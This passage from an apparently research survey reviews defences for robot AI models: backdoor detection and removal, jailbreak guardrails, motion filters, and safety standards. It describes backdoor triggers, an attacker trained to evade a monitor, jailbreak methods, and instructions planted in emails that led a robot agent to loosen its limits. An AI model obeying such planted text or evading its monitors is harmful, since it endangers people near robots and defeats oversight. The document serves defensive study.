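| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00 | 94.00 | 78.00 | 76.75 |
| π0 | 83.50 | 61.75 | 84.00 | 62.50 |
| π0.5 | 90.75 | 76.50 | 94.50 | 88.50 |

The main results give no success rates for the same attacks without the defence, so they don't show how much the defence helped. They also obscure low success rates under texture attacks on the Long suite, where OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT completed only 37 and 40 per cent of their tasks.

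This defence takes a lot of computation. With $K$ masks, each decision takes at least $K+2$ runs of the model: one on the unmasked image, one with the first mask, and one for each second mask. Trying every combination takes $K^2+K+1$ runs. One of the tests used 64 masks, so each decision would take between 66 and 4,161 runs. Lu and colleagues give no timings in their main results, but OpenVLA took about 107 milliseconds per decision in the TrustVLA tests. At that speed, 66 runs in sequence would take about seven seconds, while OpenVLA-OFT carries out the resulting chunk of actions in 0.4 seconds. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need more hardware.

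The only physical test had ten trials per condition. The robot, controlled by π0.5, succeeded in nine trials without a patch, four with the patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. Three of the six successful runs with the defence received a certificate. The improvement from four successes to six could easily be due to chance.

The size limit may also be hard to keep to in practice, because a patch on the table fills more of the wrist camera's image as the gripper approaches. Once the patch exceeds the limit, the proof no longer applies, and the system gives no warning. The proof also doesn't cover altered instructions or joint readings. It makes no assumption about how the model was trained, so it should cover a backdoor whose visual trigger fits under a mask, although the main tests don't include such a backdoor.

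### Finding the trigger in the image

TrustVLA, published in July 2026, also hides parts of the image, but only after the model's internal signals look abnormal. A model is normally more certain about some parts of a scene than others. Fu and colleagues estimated this certainty for each small square of the image in every layer of the network, and found that the triggers of BadVLA and INFUSE make it nearly uniform across the image. They combine this uniformity with two related signs into a score $R$ and set its threshold $\tau$ from clean runs, so the defender needs no examples of the trigger.

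When the score for an image $X$ exceeds the threshold, the system looks for squares that receive unusually strong attention in the later layers. It groups them into small regions, each covering at most about 6 per cent of the image, and hides one region at a time. A region $S$ counts as the cause only if hiding it returns the score to normal:

$$R(X) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad R(M_S(X)) \le \tau$$

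where $M_S$ is the operation that hides $S$. The system then fills in the region to match its surroundings, and the model chooses its action from the repaired image. If no region passes, the system signals that the robot should stop. The second condition matters because the cup that the robot is meant to grasp also attracts attention. In a test on BadVLA, choosing regions by attention alone restored success to 74.0 per cent, compared with 88.4 per cent for the full method.

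The main results are averages over the four LIBERO suites, with 500 runs per suite and condition. Without a defence, neither poisoned model completed any task when the trigger was present.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in clean runs | Success with trigger (%) | Success without trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 1,989 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 90.2 | 97.0 |
| INFUSE | 2,000 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 93.7 | 95.7 |

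Most of the remaining BadVLA failures seem to have occurred because the system did not locate the trigger exactly. When the researchers gave it the exact location, the success rate with the trigger present rose to 96.1 per cent. The system needs enough clean data to avoid false alarms. In a smaller test on stored signals, the false-alarm rate was 17.2 per cent with five clean examples and 2.5 per cent with 40.

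Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each decision in clean runs. With BadVLA's trigger on the Spatial suite, the search for a region ran in 7.5 per cent of decisions and raised the average delay from 17.6 to 49.2 milliseconds. This implies about 400 milliseconds per search, which is long enough to matter if the arm keeps moving during the search.

Fu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the monitor. They trained two versions of BadVLA with a penalty that kept the monitored signals close to normal. TrustVLA detected the trigger in all 100 runs and raised no false alarms in 100 clean ones. The evidence is encouraging but limited to one suite and one way of evading the monitor. The researchers don't claim protection against an attacker who also misleads the search for the region.

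A wooden block was the trigger for a poisoned π0.5 on a physical arm. The robot put strawberries in a bowl in 17 of 30 trials without the trigger, 1 of 30 with it, and 15 of 30 with both the trigger and TrustVLA. In a block-stacking task, the figures were 28, 1 and 24. A trigger word or starting pose has no image region to hide, so TrustVLA could at best detect that something was wrong and stop the robot.

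### Detecting backdoors on unfamiliar tasks

BadVLA disrupts the robot's movements, which may make it easier to detect than GoBA. Under GoBA, each movement can look normal, and only the choice of object is wrong. An unfamiliar task also produces unusual signals, even without an attack. *TMT*, from October 2026, describes a detector for this situation, trained on harmless runs of three LIBERO-Long tasks and tested on the others.

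The detector has two monitors. The input monitor learns what the model's internal representation of the images and instruction normally looks like, taking the previous decision into account. The transition monitor learns how each layer of the network normally changes that representation. If $H_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, the monitor predicts

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

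where $\sigma_\ell$ is the usual size of the change. A large difference between the predicted and the actual change raises an alarm, as does an unusual input.

The transition monitor makes most of the detections on unseen tasks. When the training data included every task, the input monitor alone detected 95.4 per cent of GoBA runs. On unseen tasks it detected 0.6 per cent, while the transition monitor detected 83.4 per cent. The table compares the full detector with TrustVLA on unseen tasks, using OpenVLA-OFT. Detections and false alarms are in per cent. The delay is the average number of decisions from when the trigger appears to the alarm, counting only detected runs.

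| Backdoor | TMT, detected | TMT, false alarms | TMT, delay | TrustVLA, detected | TrustVLA, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.57 |
| GoBA | 83.43 | 8.57 | 0.28 | 18.00 | 50.86 |
| DropVLA | 73.60 | 0.00 | 5.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Against GoBA, TrustVLA raised the alarm more often in harmless runs than in triggered ones. This result comes from a rival team's adaptation of TrustVLA, but it suggests that TrustVLA's near-perfect results depend on the kind of backdoor. *TMT* calls its own comparison post hoc, so its developers may have made some choices after seeing earlier results.

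The average delay for DropVLA is 5.68 decisions, or 2.3 seconds at 0.4 seconds per decision, which is too long to prevent the harm. DropVLA opens the gripper almost at once, so a knife held by the robot would already be on the floor. The delay for GoBA is about a tenth of a second, which leaves time to stop the arm before it reaches the wrong object.

The results for unseen tasks assume that the detector has already caught the backdoor once on a familiar task, which must happen before the transition monitor can focus on the most informative layer. If the trigger first appears during an unseen task, the robot may have little protection, because the input monitor alone detected only 0.6 per cent of GoBA runs and 15.2 per cent of DropVLA runs on such tasks.

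In tests on a physical WidowX arm, the detector caught every run with GoBA's trigger and raised no false alarms. It was trained on two tasks and tested on two others, with 30 runs per task. A much simpler method that looks for unusual robot positions also had a perfect score, even though it had detected only 0.6 per cent of GoBA runs on unseen tasks in simulation. The physical test was therefore too easy to show any advantage of the new detector.

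*TMT* doesn't report a test against an attacker who knows the detector. It also doesn't test a purely non-visual trigger, since its version of DropVLA used a word together with a mark in the image. The monitors process the instruction too, so they might react to a word alone.

In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) intervene on signals that come from the instruction. They identify directions in a VLA's internal representation that correspond to concepts such as petrol or poison. When dangerous concepts are too prominent, their system weakens them before the model chooses an action. They report that this reduced the success of harmful instructions and jailbreaks by more than 70 per cent. The system would probably miss a backdoor trigger, because a trigger can be an ordinary word with no dangerous meaning.

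### Removing a known backdoor

*TMT* also proposes a way to remove a backdoor by using the poisoned model as its own teacher. The model still behaves well without the trigger, so its developers run it in a clean scene and apply the same actions to a copy of the scene that contains the trigger. They then train a second copy of the model, the student, to choose the teacher's clean action in both scenes. If $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\psi$ the student, $o$ the clean observation, $\tilde o$ the triggered one and $u$ the instruction, the training minimises

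$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2+\|\pi_\psi(\tilde o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2\Big]$$

The first term preserves normal behaviour and the second teaches the student to ignore the trigger. Preliminary results on LIBERO-Long give the percentage of the user's tasks completed:

| Backdoor | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
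| BadVLA | 94.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0 | 94.6 | 0.4 | 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 95.5 |

The repair works much better than resetting or pruning weights, but the defender must already know the trigger well enough to reproduce it. An owner who has only seen a robot misbehave may not know whether a mug, a word or something else caused it. Making identical pairs of scenes is also much harder on a real table than in a simulator. These tests used the same triggers for repair and evaluation, so they don't show whether a second backdoor in the same model would survive the repair.

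## Checks on plans and motion

An owner who can't tell whether a robot's model is poisoned can still check what the model is about to make the robot do. If the model is a planner, other software can read its plan before the robot moves. With a VLA, there is no plan to read, so only the instruction and the movements can be checked. In either case, the controller can cap speed and force, and a person can press a stop button. The 61 defence records in Liu and colleagues' survey are concentrated on actions and their execution.

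None of these checks requires the robot's model to be trustworthy, but many use a language model or the robot's own cameras, so an attack that fools the robot may also fool the check.

### Guardrails for planners

A guardrail is a separate module that inspects a robot's inputs, plans or actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. RoboGuard, the subject of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), checks plans against formal rules. A second language model, called the root of trust, turns general safety rules into constraints for the current scene. It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. For a cooker, such a constraint might be

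$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{cooker on} \rightarrow \text{water in pot})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". A program then compares the plan with the formula, and if the plan breaks the rule, the planner must write another. The comparison is exact, but the language model has to write the right rule, and the description of the scene has to be true. If planted text makes the robot believe that an empty pot is full, the plan passes.

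Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six guardrails on the same planner in a simulated household, using 300 unsafe tasks and 300 safe ones. Five jailbreak methods disguised the unsafe requests: RoboPAIR, POEX (which adds ten optimised tokens to the request), and the three methods from *BADROBOT*. The main planner was GPT-4o, an old model from 2024, but they repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2.

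The table shows how often the harmful outcome occurred, averaged over the five attacks, and how often each guardrail blocked a safe request. These guardrails took only text as input. The last column gives the guardrail's own processing time per safe task, measured with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm, GPT-4o (%) | Harm, DeepSeek (%) | False alarms, DeepSeek (%) | Time (s) |
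|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74 | 41.91 | – | – |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules | Each action | 35.55 | 31.56 | 3.68 | 0.00 |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 23.85 | 23.70 | 3.34 | 7.59 |
| Llama Guard, a trained classifier | The request | 20.10 | 17.69 | 2.68 | under 1 |
| EMBGuard, a trained classifier | The request | 19.72 | 17.47 | 18.06 | under 1 |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 19.62 | 18.21 | 26.76 | under 1 |
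| MADRA, a debate between models | The request | 13.41 | 24.60 | 5.67 | 9.72 |
| RoboSafe, model-written rules | Each action | 5.75 | 15.07 | 74.92 | 22.81 |

RoboSafe has the lowest harm rates mainly because it blocks almost everything. With GPT-4o as the planner, it let through 7 per cent of harmful requests and 9 per cent of safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The robot completed only 11.33 per cent of its safe tasks, compared with 64.77 per cent without a guardrail. Llama Guard, when it checked the request, was much more useful. It let through 40 per cent of harmful requests and 97 per cent of safe ones, although a fifth of the attacks still ended in harm.

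MADRA's success depended on the planner. It missed 30 per cent of the contextual jailbreaks with GPT-4o and 61 per cent with DeepSeek, while Llama Guard missed 38 per cent of the same attacks with either planner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks adapted to each planner, but this can't be the whole reason, because the contextual jailbreak uses a fixed template.

RoboGuard's figures are also odd. By the benchmark's count, it intervened in 18 per cent of the attacks on GPT-4o. Even if every intervention had prevented a harmful outcome, the harm rate would have fallen only to about 30 per cent, but it fell to 24 per cent. The count may leave out some cases in which RoboGuard made the planner try again.

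### Why a camera image made some guardrails worse

Llama Guard and EMBGuard can also take the robot's camera image. Adding the image increased harm in every setting and with both planners, even though a picture can reveal a hazard that the request doesn't mention. Harm rose from 21.18 to 34.11 per cent when Llama Guard checked plans, and from 19.72 to 32.37 per cent when EMBGuard checked the request.

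Wang and colleagues think the image dilutes the warning in the text, because most of what it shows in a kitchen is harmless. Llama Guard's false alarms fit this explanation, falling from 21.67 per cent of safe plans to 11.71 per cent when the image was included. But Llama Guard also became worse at telling safe requests from harmful ones, as the gap between the shares of each that it let through shrank from 34 to 22 percentage points. None of the attacks altered the image, and an attacker who did so might weaken these guardrails further.

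The stage at which a guardrail acts affects how soon it can stop the robot. When Llama Guard rejected a request based on its text alone, it did so within 2 to 6 per cent of the time an unguarded run took. Plan checks can't run until there is a plan, and AgentSpec and RoboSafe often intervened after the robot had carried out some of its actions, which may be too late to prevent a spilled drink.

All of these tests involve a malicious user. They don't measure how a guardrail would handle a backdoor, where the user's request is innocent but a mug on the table changes the plan. A check on the request alone would miss this attack.

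### Three gates and a written policy

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, check the task, each action and some moments within an action. Their system, also called LEASH, is meant for general models such as GPT-6 Astra that control an arm directly. It has three gates:

- The task gate compares the user's request with the camera images before planning starts, and is the only gate that can end a task.
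- The action gate reviews each action the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner must propose another.
- The commit gate pauses a longer action just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

Each gate gets a safety score between 0 and 1 from a fast "decision model" and allows the step if the score exceeds a threshold. The planner and the gates receive the same 13 written safety rules. If the planner proposes carrying a cup of water over a laptop, the action gate can reject the route, and the planner then searches for another.

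Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a physical arm. They ran each simulated task three times and each physical task once per setting. The harm rates, in per cent, were:

| Planner | Simulation, no LEASH | Simulation, LEASH | Physical, no LEASH | Physical, LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23 | 0.00 | 15.38 | 0.00 |
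| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48 | 1.45 | 38.46 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06 | 5.80 | 15.38 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23 | 12.68 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.92 | 38.46 |

In simulation, LEASH cut GPT-6 Astra's harmful runs from 31 to none out of 276, a drop that chance can't explain. The physical result is much weaker, because Astra went from only two harmful runs to none, and no harm in 13 runs is still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20 per cent. Some of the physical runs were safe because the robot refused to work near a person. Without LEASH, every planner but Grok declined to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or to put a knife beside it. With LEASH, a few lifted the arm, but none finished the task.

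The written rules may have improved safety more than the gates did. The unguarded planners never saw those rules, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules without the gates. In simulation the task gate blocked only about half of the requests it should have blocked, and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. More than 99.9 per cent of the actions that the other two gates approved for these planners were safe, but this is weak evidence that the gates work if the planners seldom proposed anything dangerous. The rules also match the benchmark closely. One forbids carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry, which is the hazard in several of the tasks.

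LEASH works best with a planner that follows its rules. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 often ignored them and still caused harm. Some of that harm came from poor control of the arm, which hit the table and, in Grok's case, a camera. A poisoned planner might also ignore the rules, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

LEASH adds little delay to a slow planner. For Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the average run lengthened from 245 to 249 seconds. But a gate call takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, and a VLA running at 20 actions a second would carry out 30 to 40 actions in that time.

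### Eleven per cent or ninety-four

With high reasoning effort and no protection, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11 per cent of RoboRisk's simulated runs. At the same reasoning effort, it reached an unsafe outcome in 94 per cent of the ArmedAgent tasks.

RoboRisk's definition of harm is broader in most respects, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues count potential harm, so a run in which the robot carries milk over a power strip is harmful even if nothing spills. In some categories, trying to grasp the dangerous object is enough. Sun and Zhang don't count failed attempts. They do, however, count offensive drawings, as well as harmful changes to the robot's settings as soon as the agent saves them, before the arm moves.

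ArmedAgent and RoboRisk differ more in their tasks. Sun and Zhang built every ArmedAgent task around an unsafe outcome, and often the robot causes harm by doing what the user asked. In 33 of RoboRisk's 92 simulated tasks, the robot can follow its instructions safely by taking a detour or ignoring a note. Another 15 become dangerous only partway through, for example when a cat jumps into a basket.

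The difference is clearest with planted instructions. Astra obeyed none of those in RoboRisk, but in ArmedAgent they led to an unsafe outcome in 91 per cent of tasks. Many of RoboRisk's notes say that the safety checks are off and demand something plainly dangerous, such as putting a knife in someone's hand. In ArmedAgent, Sun and Zhang hid the instructions in emails, supplier updates and messages from the robot's driver software, which the agent had to read to do its job. One asked only for a lower limit on how far a joint could turn.

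The control software may also matter. In RoboRisk, the planner can end a run by reporting that it has refused. Grover's software didn't give the same model that option. Nobody has run LEASH on ArmedAgent, so LEASH's zero per cent result may not hold for tasks like those in ArmedAgent.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

An arm that hits the table hasn't misunderstood its task, so a check on meaning is the wrong tool. A motion filter instead looks at where the arm is about to go. Many such filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in mind. It is a number $h$ that stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. If $d$ is the distance between the gripper and a person, and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed, then

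$$h = d - d_{\min}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

The second condition limits how fast $h$ may shrink, and the limit gets stricter as $h$ approaches zero. When the person stands still and the gripper approaches at speed $v$, the distance shrinks at the rate $v$, so $dh/dt = -v$ and

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min})$$

If $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the minimum distance is 0.2 metres, a gripper 0.5 metres away may approach at up to 0.6 metres a second. The limit falls to 0.2 metres a second at 0.3 metres and to zero at 0.2 metres. Even if the arm always moves as fast as the rule allows, the remaining distance above the minimum halves every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero.

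If the person also moves towards the gripper at speed $w$, the limit drops to $\alpha(d-d_{\min}) - w$. The arm in the example must therefore stop when a hand reaches towards it at 0.6 metres a second, and back away when the hand moves faster.

The filter changes the model's command $u_{\text{VLA}}$ as little as it can:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

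Suppose the model commands 0.8 metres a second towards the person and 0.3 sideways. The filter lowers the speed towards the person to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. It does this whether the 0.8 came from a patch, a backdoor or an ordinary error. The filter also acts at once, so it avoids the delay that made recovery difficult in the patch-removal experiment.

All of this assumes that $d$ is right. If the camera overstates the distance by 0.2 metres, the filter uses 0.7 metres instead of 0.5 and allows a speed of 1.0 metre a second. If the error persists, the filter stops the arm when the measured distance is 0.2 metres, just as the gripper touches the person. A safety margin can compensate for a distance error up to its own size, but a larger error can lead to a collision while the arm is still moving.

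### What the filter can see

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, after the model π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way. A detector locates it in the image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in separate egg-shaped volumes and keeps the volumes apart. The calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, far less than π0.5 needs to choose an action.

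The first step is necessary because the robot has to touch some objects and avoid others. If the filter treated the cup as an obstacle, the robot could never pick it up.

Hu and colleagues added obstacles to LIBERO tasks and ran 1,600 simulated trials. The share of trials without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot knocked over fewer objects that then got in its way. On the Long suite, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. They noticed that a detour can take the arm to places the model seldom saw in training, where the arm may move erratically.

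AEGIS has a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet 31 per cent of the runs included a collision. The proof holds only if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and measured all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors at this stage, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. Others occurred because AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. These failures happened without an attacker, but someone who could make the vision-language model overlook an obstacle would remove the protection without touching the filter.

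Later filters address some of these gaps. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies the distance rule to a whole chunk of actions instead of a single action, and describes a physical arm that steered around a fragile bottle. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends the protection to several parts of the arm.

Other filters need less sensing. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's own attention to identify the target and the obstacles, and reports up to 43 per cent fewer collisions than earlier filters. However, this filter depends on the model it is meant to check. Adversarial patches and the GoBA backdoor both shift a model's attention, so they might mislead the filter too. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter for moving robots that needs only an ordinary camera. This makes it cheap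 to install, but if the robot steers by the same camera, a laser that blinds the robot also blinds the filter.

A separate sensor is safer if the same attack is unlikely to affect it. A printed patch can change a camera-based model's estimate of the distance to the table without changing a laser scanner's measurement. The filter can then use the smaller of the two distances. In the example, the camera gives 0.7 metres and the scanner 0.5, so the limit stays at 0.6 metres a second. However, the robot also slows down whenever either sensor wrongly reports something close. If one sensor stops working, the robot should stop or slow down instead of relying on the other.

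### Speed, force and the stop button

Industrial robots had safety limits long before they had language models. The main standard is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published the current version of Part 1, on the robots themselves, on 5 February 2025. Part 2, also from 2025, covers ISO's requirements for installing and running them. The new edition absorbs ISO/TS 15066, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports. According to IBF Solutions, the material is now in Part 2 and covers three ways for people and robots to work together:

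- In hand guiding, a person steers the robot directly.
- Speed and separation monitoring adjusts the robot's speed to its distance from people, much like the distance rule above.
- Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike.

A force limit still helps when the robot has not detected the person at all. It doesn't require the robot to recognise what it has hit, so an adversarial patch can't prevent the robot from stopping.

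The model must not be able to change the limit, though. In ArmedAgent, the coding agent could edit a file that set the arm's joint limits, speed caps and gripper range. Such a speed cap offers little protection, because a planted email might lead the agent to raise it. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a more robust way to switch between operating modes, using a selector that people can lock in each position, for instance with a key. The standard also accepts access codes, which are weaker here if the agent can find and type them.

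An emergency stop works whatever the model outputs, but somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 0.6 metres a second travels 60 centimetres first. A stop also can't undo what the robot has already done, such as putting a can of compressed air on a hot burner.

Much of the research in this field concerns household tasks, which ISO 10218 doesn't cover. The standard excludes consumer products, medical robots, and service robots in places open to the public. IBF Solutions explains that the standard now puts very weak robots, which pose no significant hazard, in a separate class with lower demands on their control systems. Such a robot could still injure someone if it held a sharp knife.

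*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which the European Union adopted on 14 June 2023 to replace the Machinery Directive, sets safety requirements for machinery in general, for both consumers and professional users. The requirements cover emergency stops, the reliability of control systems and "protection against corruption", among other subjects. The regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably include many of the arms in these studies. It also excludes household appliances covered by certain other EU rules on electrical products, so whether it applies to a home robot may depend on how the law classifies the robot.

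Two of the regulation's definitions are directly relevant to robots that run learned models. A "safety component" can be software, so a guardrail or motion filter sold separately may count as one if its failure would endanger people. A "substantial modification" can be digital, so an owner who fine-tunes a robot's model might be making one, but only if the change creates or increases a risk that requires new protective measures of the kinds the regulation names.

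Limits on speed and force make a collision less severe, and distance monitoring can prevent one. Neither helps when the robot gently delivers the wrong object. In RoboHarm tests on a physical robot, Sun and colleagues recorded only 8 refusals in 254 trials with instructions to put a lithium power bank in water or a can of compressed air on a burner. An arm could do either at a few centimetres a second, with a light grip and nobody within reach, without breaking any limit on speed, force or distance. It could also leave a knife within a child's reach without breaking those limits.

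To prevent this, a check has to recognise the object and predict what will happen to it, as LEASH's gates try to do. The check then depends on cameras and learned models again. With GPT-6 Astra as the planner, LEASH's task gate judged 81 per cent of requests correctly in simulation but 73 per cent on the physical robot. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the robot's poorer camera images made the hazards harder to see.
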